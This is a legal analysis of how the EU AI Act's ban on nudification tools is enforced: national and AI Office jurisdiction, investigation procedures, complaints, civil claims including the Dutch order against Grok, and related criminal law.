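Article 70(1) requires national authorities to use their powers "independently, impartially and without bias". It doesn't require them to be separate from the government, and member states have interpreted this freedom broadly. In Hungary, the market surveillance authority is a government minister. The GDPR is stricter and requires data protection authorities to have "complete independence".

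The issue has caused most debate in Italy. A 2025 law made ACN the market surveillance authority, and a legislative decree of October 2026 tasked it with supervising AI systems. The prime minister appoints and can dismiss ACN's director. Cavalli considers this a weakness, and points out that Prime Minister Giorgia Meloni has been a target of sexual deepfakes. Her experience could make the government more willing to enforce the ban, but it also gives her a personal interest in some cases.

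Political control of an authority is unlikely to have much effect on a case against an anonymous nudification site, because no government has an obvious reason to protect one. It could affect a case in which a governing party made a fake nude of an opponent, or a public body misused an image generator. The authority would then have to investigate people close to those who appoint its leaders. A company could also claim that an order against it was political, but it would still need to show that the order was wrong or the procedure unfair.

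Italy's choice also makes less use of its data protection authority, the Garante, which already has experience with these services. On 1 October 2025 the Garante urgently restricted Clothoff, an app that undresses people in photographs, and opened an investigation into nudification apps in general. In January 2026 it began investigating Grok, a case that later passed to the Irish authority. Under the AI Act, Italy gave the Garante only the limited role that Article 74 reserves for data protection authorities, mainly for high-risk systems in areas such as policing. The Garante can still act under the GDPR, so Italian enforcement will depend partly on how well the two bodies share their knowledge.

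Article 70(3) also requires member states to give their authorities adequate money, equipment and permanent staff with expertise in AI, data protection, fundamental rights and other fields. Member states must report on these resources every two years, with the next report due by August 2027. Staff numbers are only a rough guide to readiness for this ban, because a dedicated nudification site needs little technical analysis, but finding its owner may take experienced investigators.

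Authorities that have their powers don't need to wait for victims to come forward. Die Grünen's *Schilling/van Sparrentak/Grüne* (2026) describes a letter in which 81 members of the European Parliament from the green, left, liberal and social democratic groups urged the Commission to enforce the ban actively from the first day instead of waiting for complaints. National authorities could do the same by testing the most popular sites. Nine of the ten sites in the Agora study were still online on 2 December. The authorities therefore have a lot of work to do, but this isn't evidence that they have failed, since even a fast case under Article 79 normally takes several weeks.

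### Fines for prohibited practices so far

It is unclear whether any authority has yet fined anyone for a practice that Article 5 prohibits. Neither Cavalli nor NewsIreland.EU, both writing after the ban began to apply, mentions such a fine, even for the older prohibitions. A small fine could have gone unnoticed. Member states must report their fines to the Commission every year, but under the AI Act national authorities, unlike the AI Office, don't have to publish each decision.

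The AI Act's timetable would explain why there were few or no enforcement cases. The rules on fines began to apply six months after the original prohibitions. Articles 74 and 79, which contain the Act's own investigation rules and procedure, began to apply only on 2 August 2026. Before then, an authority would have needed suitable powers under national law, and many countries had no authority.

The closest Italian precedent is the Garante's action against Clothoff, which was an urgent restriction under data protection law, not a fine under the AI Act. It shows that an authority can act against a nudification app under existing law. A country still waiting for its AI legislation could ask its data protection authority to do the same.

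## The AI Office: which cases it takes and how it decides them

The AI Office handles cases against the providers of the best-known chatbots and image generators, but it has no power under the AI Act over most dedicated nudification sites. By 5 December 2026, three days after the ban began to apply, the Office had not announced any cases under it.

Under Article 3(47), quoted in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 75a*, every reference to the AI Office in the Act means the Commission, so the Office is not a separate agency. Its officials investigate, but the Commission decides whether to fine a company.

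### Which systems belong to the AI Office

Article 75(1) makes the AI Office "exclusively competent" for two groups of AI systems. A national authority can't use the AI Act against the provider of one of these systems, even if most of the victims live in its country. National bodies still enforce other laws, such as the GDPR.

The first group consists of systems based on a general-purpose AI model, where the same provider developed both. Since the 2026 amendment, the model and the system can also come from different providers within the same undertaking. Under the old wording, a company might have avoided central supervision by training its model in one subsidiary and running its chatbot from another.

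Four kinds of system stay with national authorities even if they meet this condition:

- systems related to products under the EU safety laws in Annex I, such as toys and medical devices
- systems for critical infrastructure, such as the electricity supply
- certain systems that police forces, border authorities or financial institutions provide
- systems for the administration of justice.

The European Parliament and Council say these exceptions exist mainly because such sectors already have specialised supervision. The exceptions will rarely matter for the ban. They would apply, for example, to a toy camera that could undress people in photographs, if its maker had also trained the general-purpose model inside it.

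The second group consists of systems that are, or form part of, a very large online platform or search engine. It doesn't matter who trained the model, and the wording of Article 75(1) doesn't extend the four exceptions to this group.

Some services belong to both groups. OpenAI develops both ChatGPT and the models behind it, and the Commission has also designated ChatGPT a very large search engine, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026). Grok runs on its developer's own models and is built into X, a very large platform in the same corporate group. If last winter's Grok episode happened today, the AI Office would handle the AI Act case.

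The AI Office supervises a deployer of these systems only if it is also the provider or belongs to the provider's group. If the gossip website in Madrid used ChatGPT to make fake nudes of an actress, the Spanish authority would investigate the website and the AI Office would investigate OpenAI. Each would probably need the other's help, since the record of what the website's staff typed is on OpenAI's servers.

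### How the rule applies to common cases

| System | Who supervises the provider | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot that makes pictures with its maker's own general-purpose model | AI Office | One company developed both |
| Outside supplier's image generator built into a very large social network | AI Office | It is part of the platform |
| Nudification site running another company's open-weight model | National authority | Different companies, and the site is too small |
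| Phone app that sends photographs to a rented model | National authority | Different companies, and the app is too small |
| Nudification site that trained a narrow model of its own | National authority | The model is not general-purpose |
| Nudification app listed in a very large app store | Probably a national authority | The store only lists the app |

The second case can give one company two supervisors. A small firm whose generator is built into a very large social network answers to the AI Office for that version. If the firm also offers the generator on its own website, and the generator runs on another company's model, it answers to a national authority for the website. The AI Office and the national authority could disagree about whether the same filter is adequate.

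When an app runs on a rented model, the AI Office has no authority over the app, but it does supervise the company that rents out the model. If that company also sells a photo editor based on the model, the AI Office supervises the editor too.

It is harder to tell which authority supervises a chatbot that uses several models. A company might build its own language model but license the image generator from another developer. The chatbot as a whole is based on the company's own general-purpose model, which suggests that the AI Office should take the case. But a national authority could also claim it, because the part that makes the fakes comes from another developer. The AI Office probably has the stronger claim, because Article 75(1) refers to the system and not to its separate functions, and because this reading keeps the whole chatbot under one supervisor.

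The app store case depends on the words "integrated into". The largest app stores are very large platforms, but the apps people download from them run separately on users' phones. If listing an app counted as integrating it, the AI Office would have to supervise nearly every AI app in the EU, and the limits on the first group would have little purpose. By contrast, a tool that people open and use without leaving a social network is probably part of the platform, even if an unrelated developer runs it under another name.

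### Why most nudification sites go to national authorities

Dedicated nudification sites rarely fit either group. Few of their operators have the money to train a general-purpose model, and they don't need to, because they can download or rent one. *The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today* (Mantzarlis, 2026) examined the ten most-visited sites and found that at least two were sending photographs to a model they labelled as Qwen, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Unless Alibaba or one of its affiliates also runs those sites, they are outside the first group.

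The AI Office normally has no jurisdiction over an operator who fine-tunes an open model, because a small modification doesn't make the operator the provider of a new general-purpose model.

The sites are also far too small for the second group. The threshold for a very large service is 45 million monthly users. According to Mantzarlis, all ten sites together had 6.3 million visits from the EU in October, an average of 630,000 each, and one user can account for many visits. A site that only returns a picture to the person who ordered it also may not be an online platform under the DSA, since a platform has to spread its users' content to the public.

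This division limits how the Commission can respond to the demands it received on the first day of the ban. According to Die Grünen, Lena Schilling, an Austrian Green MEP, said that the Commission now had the tool and had to use it, and that the sites should go offline immediately. The Commission can press app stores and search engines under the DSA, but it can't issue the AI Act order itself for most of these sites. Schilling's party made a more accurate appeal because it also addressed the member states.

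It also gives one useful power to the wrong regulator. Mantzarlis concludes that regulators need either full visibility into how the sites process uploaded photographs or a legally protected way to test them with real pictures that people have donated. Article 75a(6) expressly allows the AI Office to order a company to provide access to its system and explain how it works. National authorities, who have to deal with most of the sites, must rely on their more general power to demand technical information. They also can't easily get help with the underlying model, because Article 75(3) lets them obtain information about a general-purpose model through the AI Office only when they are investigating a high-risk system.

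An authority may not know at first whether a case belongs to it, because many sites hide their owners and the models they use. The Act has no special procedure for settling disputes over which authority is competent. A company could therefore ask a court to annul an order on the ground that the wrong authority issued it, and a national authority would be wise to consult the AI Office early when in doubt.

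### How a national authority refers a case

Suppose the Slovenian authority finds in February 2027 that a large American company's chatbot will undress people in photographs if users slightly reword their requests. The company trained the image model itself and has its European headquarters in Dublin. Slovenia can't order the company to change the chatbot, but under Article 75(2a) it can ask the AI Office to assess the matter.

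Slovenia needs "well-founded and sufficient reasons" to suspect a breach. It sends the request through its single point of contact, names the company, describes the facts and the provisions at issue, and explains why it suspects a breach, including any harm to victims. The request would rest mainly on the test results Slovenia already has.

The AI Office must take "utmost account" of the request, but it doesn't have to open a case. It must answer without undue delay and within four months. If it receives the request on 1 March, it has until 1 July to tell Slovenia either that it intends to use its powers or why it won't. If it goes ahead, it must report major developments and the outcome. The European Parliament and Council say it should report, for example, the opening of proceedings, a fine, or a withdrawal from the market.

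Four months is a long time to wait for a first answer compared with a national case, where an undisputed measure against an app can count as justified about nine weeks after the authority shares its findings with the company. The Act sets no penalty if the AI Office misses the deadline. Slovenia's government could sue the Commission for failure to act, but the judgment would probably come long after the answer.

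A second, looser rule in Article 75a(2) lets an authority ask the AI Office to look into a breach if it has "reason to suspect" one. It doesn't specify what the request must contain or when the AI Office must reply. An authority that wants a guaranteed answer should therefore meet the stricter conditions of Article 75(2a).

Austria, Belgium and Croatia can't refer cases until they appoint an authority. People there still have some protection against the largest services, because the AI Office can also act on its own initiative or after a complaint.

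### Information requests and the start of an investigation

Before 2026, the AI Office had wide responsibilities but few specific powers to investigate AI systems. The law firm CMS noted at the time that the Office lacked a set of powers like the Commission's under the DSA. Articles 75a to 75d now provide these powers, and their procedures resemble those the Commission uses in DSA and competition cases.

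The AI Office can use its powers before it formally starts an investigation. In the Dublin case, it would probably begin with questions about the chatbot's filters, the company's own tests, reports of misuse and the dates of any repairs. It can ask in two ways:

| | Simple request | Request by decision |
|---|---|---|
| Must the company answer? | No | Yes |
| Can a false or misleading answer lead to a fine? | Yes | Yes |
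| Can an incomplete answer lead to a fine? | The request need not warn of one | Yes |
| Can the company challenge it in court? | The request need not mention review | Yes |

In both kinds of request, the AI Office must state the legal basis, the purpose, the information it wants and the deadline for providing it. It also sends a copy to the national authority of the country where the company or its legal representative is located, in this case Ireland.

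The Office has already used the milder form with providers of general-purpose AI models. On 24 August 2026, three weeks after its enforcement powers took effect, it sent them its first formal requests, titled "Simple request for information", according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. These requests predate the ban and concern the separate duties of model providers, but a company suspected of breaking the ban can probably expect a similar first letter.

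The AI Office can also order a company to keep all the data and documents the Office considers necessary. Without such an order, a chatbot company might routinely delete user requests and generated pictures after a few weeks, and with them the evidence of how often its filters failed.

The AI Office needs "reasonable grounds to suspect" a breach before it can start a formal investigation, which it does by taking a decision and notifying the company. The Slovenian test results should easily be enough if officials in Brussels could repeat them.

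### Inspections

The AI Office can inspect a company remotely or at its premises in the EU. Its officials may enter business premises, examine and copy records, question staff, record their answers, and seal rooms and documents for as long as the inspection requires. They must inform the national authority before the inspection. If someone obstructs them, that authority must help, with the police if necessary.

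In some countries, officials need a judge's permission to enter. The judge checks that the planned measures are neither arbitrary nor excessive, and can ask why the AI Office suspects a breach and how serious it is. But the judge may not decide whether the inspection is necessary or demand the AI Office's case file. Only the Court of Justice of the EU can rule on whether the AI Office's decision is lawful, so a company cannot reopen the case in a national court just before an inspection.

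Many cases about fake nudes won't require an inspection of the company's offices, since officials can test a public chatbot remotely. An inspection is more useful for finding out what the company knew. An internal message warning that a filter had failed, followed by months without a fix, would be strong evidence that the company didn't correct misuse it had observed.

The AI Office can delegate some of its work. Under Article 75a(5), the Irish authority could question staff in Dublin on its behalf, using Irish procedural law. The AI Office may also appoint outside experts and auditors, as well as investigators from national authorities if those authorities agree. A scientific panel of independent experts selected by the Commission can advise enforcers at both EU and national level, according to the European Parliament's *Enforcement of the AI Act* (2026).

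### Dialogue and commitments

The AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the company before it requests any measure. According to WSGR Data Advisor, a publication of the law firm Wilson Sonsini, the office already prefers to begin this way with AI models, and these dialogues may intensify now that it has formal powers.

During the proceedings, the company can offer commitments under Article 75b. The Dublin company might promise to block any edit that removes clothing from an uploaded photograph, let outside experts test the filter every three months, and fix each reported weakness within two days. If the AI Office is satisfied, it makes the commitments legally binding and declares that it has no further grounds for action. If it thinks they won't ensure compliance, it must reject them in a decision that gives reasons.

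The AI Office can reopen the case if the facts change materially, the company breaks its commitments, or the decision relied on incomplete, incorrect or misleading information. A broken commitment can also lead to a fine.

Commitments can protect victims sooner than a long dispute about whether a filter was "adequate", but the AI Office then closes the case without finding a breach. The company is normally not fined for the fakes its chatbot has already made, victims have no official finding to point to, and other companies learn little about what the law allows. Commitments would make no sense for a service whose only purpose is nudification, because the only adequate commitment would be to shut down.

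### Preliminary findings, decision and publication

If the AI Office intends to find a breach, it first sends the company its preliminary findings. These must explain the measures the AI Office is considering taking or thinks the company should take. After the company has replied, the AI Office can either adopt a decision that the company has broken the law or close the case by a decision that takes effect immediately.

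If the AI Office decides against the company, it can order the company to comply within a reasonable period and can also fine it. The company must report what it intends to do and, later, what it has done. Before deciding to restrict the chatbot in a country or withdraw it from that market, the AI Office must notify the national authority there.

Articles 75a to 75c set no deadline for any of these steps, apart from the five-year time limits for fines and enforcement. National authorities, by contrast, must require a company to correct its system within 15 working days at most once they find a breach. A full procedure at the AI Office, with inspections and access to the file, could well take more than a year, and the chatbot might keep making fakes in the meantime.

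However, the AI Office can probably act faster in an urgent case. It can order corrective measures, such as stopping supply, under Article 16(3) of Regulation (EU) 2019/1020. The Dublin company would object that this bypasses its right to preliminary findings, since recital 33 forbids the AI Office from using a general power to avoid the limits on a more specific one. But the same recital names Article 16(3) as a power that remains available. Article 75c(5) also lists corrective actions under Article 16 separately from decisions that find a breach, which suggests they are different routes. The company would still have a right to be heard, although in an urgent case the hearing could follow the order.

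The AI Office must publish its decisions under Articles 75b and 75c, including the parties' names, the main content and any penalties. This duty covers binding commitments and closed cases as well as fines, but not the decision to start an investigation under Article 75a. National authorities have no such duty under the Act, so other companies will probably learn more about what the ban requires from the AI Office's cases than from national ones.

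### The company's defence and review in court

Article 75d guarantees the company's rights of defence. The main one is access to the AI Office's file, on terms the two sides negotiate. If they can't agree, for example because the file contains a competitor's description of its own filters, the AI Office sets the terms. The company can't see internal documents or the AI Office's correspondence with national authorities, which would include the Slovenian request. But if the AI Office wanted to rely on Slovenia's test results, it would have to give the company a fair chance to dispute them.

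The AI Office must usually give the company at least 10 working days to comment before taking a measure, as in national cases. The company probably also has a limited right to silence. In *Orkem* (1989), a competition case, the Court of Justice held that a company must hand over facts and documents but need not give answers that amount to admitting a breach. The Dublin company would therefore have to disclose how often its filter failed, but not concede that the filter was inadequate.

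The company can challenge a final decision before the EU courts, starting at the General Court, normally within two months. The judges usually examine only whether the decision is lawful, and can annul it if it isn't. For fines and periodic payments, they can also raise or lower the amount. A challenge doesn't automatically suspend the decision, so the company would have to correct its chatbot in the meantime unless a judge ordered otherwise. It normally can't challenge preliminary findings separately, since they don't yet bind it.

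### The arguments for central supervision

The European Parliament and Council justify the AI Office's role mainly by the reach of large chatbots and the need for consistent decisions. A chatbot with tens of millions of users can cause harm in every member state at once, and one supervisor can correct the problem for all of them. The Commission also has sole responsibility for general-purpose models and supervises very large platforms under the DSA. If 27 national authorities supervised the chatbots built on those models, they might reach different conclusions about a product the Commission was already examining.

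This argument is especially strong for the second provider test, under which an authority must judge whether safeguards are "reasonable and adequate". Slovenia might accept a filter that Denmark considers too weak. National procedures can resolve such disputes, but a single decision avoids them.

Expertise is another reason. A supervisor that sees the documentation of many models can compare their safeguards more easily than an authority that sees one product. Few small countries could build a team able to examine the largest companies' models, so scrutiny of those companies would be very uneven if it were left to national authorities. The argument is weaker for dedicated nudification sites, because their advertising often proves the violation, and the law sensibly leaves most of them to national authorities.

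### Staff and money

The most common doubt about the AI Office is whether it has enough staff. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* reports a parliamentary reply in which Virkkunen said the office employs more than 140 people, over 40 of them in its AI safety unit. Most of the safety unit have a technical background, particularly in cybersecurity. Neither figure shows how many people work on the nudification ban.

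Other figures from 2026 are similar but not identical. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, counted 36 people in the unit that evaluates models. A few days later, McNeil (2026), in *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking*, reported that the Office was adding 38 people to monitor AI companies, whose concerns would include sexually explicit material. These may be largely the same people as the safety unit, so adding the 38 to the total of 140 could count them twice. According to Uuk's summary of its report, the New York Times still put the safety unit at about 40 in late September.

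The Office has grown considerably. About half a year before the model rules began to apply in August 2025, Axel Voss, a German conservative MEP, counted around 85 staff, only about 30 of them working on implementing the AI Act. He called the Office massively understaffed, asked for more than 200 people for that work, and noted that the United Kingdom's AI Safety Institute had over 150. The Office also had funding and recruitment problems. In 2025, Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* put its funding at €46.5 million, less than half of what the British institute started with, and found at least two employees who had left for that institute that year.

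When the Commission proposed to centralise more enforcement in November 2025, it planned to hire 53 more people, according to Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU’s AI Office seeks over 50 staff to support centralized operations*. They would work on centralised enforcement and on a regulatory sandbox, where companies test new systems under supervision. Article 64(3) of the final law provides for "adequate resources" but sets no number, and these resources still depend on the EU's annual budget negotiations.

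The AI Office is short of staff, but this may affect the ban less than other parts of the Act. Testing whether a chatbot will undress people in images takes far less expertise than testing whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon. The legal work could be the greater burden, because a large company can dispute the meaning of every term in the safeguards test. The Office could manage one or two such cases, but it might not be able to handle a steady flow of referrals from 27 countries, each entitled to an answer within four months, particularly if the same staff have to respond to new incidents involving the most advanced models.

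### Political pressure and divided responsibility

The Commission enforces the AI Act but also proposes laws and negotiates trade agreements, so it has more reasons than a specialised regulator to hesitate before fining a foreign company. Most of the chatbots it supervises belong to American firms, and McNeil reports that large EU antitrust fines on such firms have irritated President Trump. The New York Times, as summarised by Uuk, found that the Commission's leaders had not decided whether to step up regulation, given the possible economic and geopolitical harm if other countries didn't follow. Speaking about loss of control over advanced models rather than fake nudes, Voss, who belongs to the same party as Commission President Ursula von der Leyen, said that enforcement of the AI Act was not at the level he would like.

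The law only partly protects the AI Office from this pressure. Article 70(1) of the AI Act requires national authorities to act independently and impartially, but the Act doesn't make the AI Office independent of the rest of the Commission. The EU Treaties forbid commissioners to take instructions from governments, but don't prevent them from taking a trade dispute into account when deciding on a fine.

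There is also evidence that the Commission is willing to accept the political consequences of enforcement. McNeil reports that the EU fined large technology companies billions of euros in the week before the Commission's enforcement powers took effect. Virkkunen has promised that the Commission "will not hesitate" to hold providers to account if they do too little against nudification. A case about fake nudes would probably cause less conflict with Washington than one about competition, because the United States has its own rules on removing such images. National authorities also face political pressure, and a small country might find it harder than the Commission to resist a company that employs thousands of people there.

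A more practical problem is that a single incident can lead to two cases under different supervisors. If an advertising agency in Milan used a chatbot to make fake nudes, the Italian authority would have to judge the agency's purpose while the AI Office judged the chatbot's safeguards. The agency might blame the chatbot, and the chatbot's provider might blame the agency for getting round its filters.

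Article 75(1b) requires national authorities to help the AI Office, which must consult them where appropriate, but neither has to wait for the other's decision. Dividing the work is also difficult within the Commission. In Uuk's summary of her analysis, Lena-Maria Böswald of the think tank interface thinks the main remaining gap between the DSA and the AI Act is institutional, and she wants the Commission's two enforcement teams to connect their risk assessments.

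### Cases so far

The European Commission's press release of 2 December mentions no investigation under the AI Act, only the DSA requests to app stores, Google Search and Meta. The AI Office could already be asking companies questions, or even have started an investigation, without publishing anything.

The AI Office also can't use the ban to pursue a provider for pictures that a chatbot made before 2 December 2026. It would have to show that the system still lacked adequate safeguards after that date, but earlier incidents could prove that the provider knew of the weakness. Since the Office prefers to begin with dialogue, its first published decision under the ban may well contain binding commitments instead of a fine.

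## Complaints, court claims and criminal law

Anyone can complain to an authority about a nudification tool, and a victim can also go to court without waiting for the authority. A complaint is free and needs little evidence, but the authority decides what to do with it. A court has to rule on a valid claim, but the victim must prove the case and may have to pay a lawyer. Separately, criminal law mainly applies to the people who make and share the images.

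### Complaining to an authority

Any person or organisation with "grounds to consider" that someone has breached the AI Act can complain, under the European Union's *Article 85 Right to lodge a complaint with a market surveillance authority* (2024). The complainant doesn't have to be the person in the picture, so a parent, a school or a women's rights group can complain. The law firm A&O Shearman warns in *Zooming in on AI* that such a broad right could be abused. A company might use it to harass a competitor, for instance.

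A person needs grounds to complain, but the grounds can fall short of proof. A useful complaint would name the service, describe what it did and when, and include any advertising that shows its purpose. The complainant doesn't need to know who owns the service, since the authority has powers to find out. Nobody should attach a sexual fake of a child, because possessing or sending one can be a crime even with good intentions. It is safer to describe the picture and ask the police how to preserve it as evidence.

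Complaints about most dedicated nudification sites go to a national authority. The Commission runs an online form for complaints about the chatbots and other systems that the AI Office supervises. According to the European Commission's *AI Act complaints tool*, complainants must state the country where the incident occurred, describe the suspected breach in detail, and give their name and contact details. They can write in any official EU language. The AI Office treats complaints confidentially and tells people if a case is outside its remit. It may pass the case to a national authority if the complainant consents.

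The form doesn't cover breaches of other laws, so a victim can't use it to have an image removed under the DSA. It also isn't anonymous, but people with a professional connection to a provider can report anonymously through a separate whistleblower tool, according to PPC Land's *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems* (2026). For example, an engineer could use the tool to report that a chatbot's filter has been failing for months.

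Article 85 doesn't require people to complain to the authority in their own country. An Austrian victim, who has no national authority to turn to, could probably complain to Germany's Bundesnetzagentur about an app that is also available in Germany.

The authority must take a complaint into account and handle it under its own procedures, but Article 85 doesn't oblige it to open a case or reply by a certain date. However, Article 79 requires it to evaluate a system once there is "sufficient reason" to consider the system a risk, and strong evidence can meet that threshold. The AI Office's four-month deadline applies only to requests from national authorities. Someone harmed through the use of a large chatbot may therefore benefit from persuading a national authority to refer the case.

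The GDPR gives complainants stronger rights than the AI Act does. A data protection authority must inform them of the progress or outcome of their complaint within three months, and they can go to court if it doesn't. Nudification apps process photographs of recognisable people, so a victim can often complain under both laws.

### Can a victim enforce the ban in court?

The European Commission's press release of 2 December states that people and organisations can enforce the ban "directly in court". This right comes from general EU law, under which a regulation applies in every member state without national legislation, and national courts must protect the rights it gives to individuals. No article of the AI Act expressly gives people and organisations the right to enforce the ban in court.

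The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) apply this principle to the older prohibitions in Article 5. They conclude that these prohibitions have "direct effect", so affected people can enforce them in national courts and ask for interim injunctions (temporary orders made before the final judgment), though a court could disagree.

The Commission is probably right, at least about orders to stop. In *Muñoz* (2002), the Court of Justice held that a fruit trader must be able to sue a competitor for breaching EU quality standards for grapes, even though public authorities also enforced those standards. A victim of nudification has a stronger claim to the law's protection than the trader did, since the ban's recitals mention victims' dignity and private life. A provider might reply that the safeguards test is too vague for a judge to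 apply without an expert authority. That would be a weak defence for a site that advertises nudification, but a judge might well hesitate to decide whether a large chatbot's filters match the state of the art.

Damages are less certain. The AI Act contains no express right to them, according to *European Commission publishes guidance on prohibited AI practices* (2025) by the law firm Paul, Weiss. The Commission's guidelines leave liability to other EU and national laws, which determine who must pay, whether the victim has to prove fault, and what counts as damage.

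Under some national laws, including Germany's, people can claim damages from someone who breaches a rule that protects individuals. In *Mercedes-Benz Group* (2023), the Court of Justice found such protection in technical product law. It held that car buyers must be able to claim compensation from a manufacturer that installed an illegal device to defeat emissions controls. A victim could argue that the same reasoning applies to the ban.

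The GDPR allows compensation for distress caused by unlawful use of a photograph, with no minimum level of seriousness. Victims could also use the new Product Liability Directive, (EU) 2024/2853, which covers software placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and doesn't require proof of fault. Courts must presume that a product is defective if it breaches a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the harm the victim suffered. But the victim must have suffered a recognised kind of damage, such as a medically recognised psychological injury, so humiliation alone would not be enough.

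Recital 16 leaves national rights to one's image, privacy and dignity unchanged. These are often the simplest basis for a claim, because the victim doesn't have to show that a provider's safeguards were inadequate. If she doesn't know which app made the picture, it is hard to claim damages from the provider, but she can still sue the person who shared it.

### Collective actions

Directive (EU) 2020/1828 lets approved organisations, such as consumer associations, sue on behalf of many people. It applies to breaches of the EU laws listed in its first annex, and Article 110 of the AI Act added the Act to that list. An organisation can ask for an order to stop the breach without having to name individual victims or prove that anyone lost money or that the company was at fault. It can also seek compensation for a group.

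The directive protects consumers. Someone who pays for a nudification app is a consumer, but the woman whose photograph he uploads may not be, since she has bought nothing and may never have heard of the app. An organisation could argue that an illegal app harms consumers in general, which might be enough to obtain an order stopping it. Compensation for the women depicted would be harder to claim under the directive. National rules on collective claims can be broader, as they were in the best-known European case so far.

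### The Dutch order against Grok

On 26 March 2026, a court in Amsterdam ordered X and its chatbot Grok to stop generating sexual images of people without their consent. *Dutch court orders X, Grok to stop AI-generated sexual abuse content* (Jahangir, 2026) reports that it was the first European court to issue a binding injunction against an AI image generator over such content. Offlimits, a Dutch organisation that combats online sexual abuse, brought the case because it thought regulators were moving too slowly.

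The court was faster. The judgment of the Amsterdam District Court (2026) records that Offlimits demanded an end to the images on 4 February, applied for summary proceedings on 19 February and got a hearing date of 12 March. The order came two weeks after the hearing, five weeks after the application. According to the European Audiovisual Observatory, the court accepted that the matter was urgent because it had justified doubts about whether the measures the companies had already taken worked.

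The court banned the companies from undressing Dutch residents in images without their explicit consent, and from making or distributing child sexual abuse material in the Netherlands. X may not offer Grok on its platform while the chatbot can produce such content. The companies also had to explain to Offlimits in writing how they had complied. The penalty for disobeying the order is €100,000 a day, up to €10 million for each of three companies, according to PPC Land's *Dutch court bans Grok from generating non-consensual nude images* (2026). Under Dutch law, these penalties go to the claimant.

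The case predates the ban and so is not a precedent for enforcing it. Offlimits (2026) relied on privacy and portrait rights, the GDPR, the DSA, Dutch criminal law and general civil law. These grounds can also lead to an order broader than the ban. Cyprus Mail's *Dutch court rules against Grok over AI generated undressing images* (2026) quotes the order as covering people "partially or wholly stripped naked", while the ban applies only to pictures that show intimate parts or sexual activity. A fake image of a colleague in a bikini could therefore breach the Dutch order but not the AI Act. However, summary proceedings produce only a provisional judgment, and the order binds only the companies in the case.

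A case in Britain, where the AI Act doesn't apply, may test whether a court will also order specific technical changes. The MP Jess Asato has asked the High Court to make xAI build permanent safeguards into its chatbot, Grok, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *UK MP asks High Court to force xAI to stop Grok making*.

### The two criminal law directives

EU directives require member states to make certain conduct a crime, but national law defines the offences and national courts try them. Under Directive 2011/93/EU, the maximum prison sentence must be at least three years for producing child sexual abuse material, two for distributing it and one for possessing it. Member states may exempt someone who makes a realistic synthetic image purely for private use, provided that no abuse images were used to make it and there is no risk that it will spread.

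The directive's definition covers only sexual organs and sexually explicit conduct, so it may not cover a fake that shows only a girl's bare breasts, although recital 12 counts bare female breasts as intimate parts for point (ba). National criminal law can go further than the directive.

Directive (EU) 2024/1385, on violence against women and domestic violence, also protects adults. Member states must make it a crime to produce or alter material so that someone appears to be engaged in sexually explicit activities, and to make it accessible to the public without that person's consent. The offence applies when the conduct is intentional and likely to cause serious harm. The maximum sentence must be at least one year in prison. Threatening to publish such material in order to coerce someone is also an offence.

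The directive is narrower than the ban in two ways. First, making a fake and keeping it is not an offence, and sending it to one friend may not count as making it public. Second, the wording on manipulated material mentions only sexual activities, so it doesn't clearly cover a fake of someone standing naked. A separate offence covers publishing images of a person's intimate parts, but a defendant could argue that the body in a fake isn't the victim's.

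Member states have until 14 June 2027 to adopt the necessary laws. CaraComp's *EU AI Act* (2026) notes that this leaves about six months in which the ban applies but the criminal rules are not yet in place everywhere. The gap is smaller in countries that acted early. Dutch law, for example, already prohibits making and distributing deepfake nudes without consent, according to Jahangir.

### When a fine could block a prosecution

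The same conduct can breach both the ban and criminal law. Recital 15 allows prosecution alongside the ban, but requires member states to respect *ne bis in idem*, the rule that nobody may be tried or punished twice for the same conduct. The rule is relevant when a fine under the AI Act counts as a criminal penalty.

To decide whether a fine counts as criminal, courts look at how national law classifies the offence, whether the penalty is meant to punish, and how severe it can be. In *Volkswagen Group Italia* (2023), the Court of Justice treated a €5 million fine from Italy's competition and consumer authority as criminal, even though Italian law called it administrative. A fine for breaching the ban, which can reach €35 million or more, would very probably count as criminal too. An order to withdraw an app would not, because its purpose is to prevent further harm.

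The rule only bars a second case against the same person about the same facts. An authority can fine the Lisbon company while a prosecutor charges its director, because the two are separate persons in law. Someone who runs a nudification business alone, however, would be the same person in both cases. If an authority fines the man in Vienna who sells fakes and the fine becomes final, he could argue that a criminal court can no longer try him for making them. A prosecutor could reply that a penalty as small as his, at most €350, isn't criminal, or that publishing the pictures was separate conduct. It would still be safer for the authority to consult the prosecutor before imposing the fine.

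In *bpost* (2022), the Court of Justice accepted two sets of proceedings over the same conduct if clear rules provide for both, the proceedings pursue different aims, the authorities coordinate and act close together in time, and the combined penalty is proportionate. Member states that want to allow both should write such rules into their penalty laws.

### A pupil uses an app on a classmate

A 15-year-old boy in Cologne uploads a school photograph of a 14-year-old classmate to the Lisbon company's app. He posts the resulting fake, which shows her fully naked in a sexual pose, in a group chat, and another pupil copies it to a social network.

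| Target | Main law | Possible result |
|---|---|---|
| The boy | German criminal and civil law | Juvenile proceedings, an order to stop, damages |
| The Lisbon company | The ban, the GDPR and national civil law | A fine, withdrawal of the app, an order to stop, damages |
| The image online | The DSA, the GDPR and national image rights | Removal |

Criminal responsibility starts at 14 in Germany, so a juvenile court could try the boy for producing and distributing child sexual abuse material. The exemption for private use wouldn't apply because he shared the picture. The girl could also sue him for violating her right to her own image, and a court could award damages if he was mature enough to understand what he was doing. The pupil who copied the picture may be liable as well.

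The ban itself probably doesn't apply to the boy, because he used the app privately. However, the European Commission's 2025 guidelines state that criminal activities "cannot be considered purely personal", even without financial gain. If a court applied that view to the boy, he could be a deployer and face a fine under the AI Act. But that reading fits poorly with the definition of a deployer, and it would oddly make a child's status under a product law depend on whether he had reached the age of criminal responsibility. Because he is not an undertaking, his theoretical maximum fine would also be €35 million, far above the limit for many nudification businesses. An authority has little reason to pursue him when criminal law already applies.

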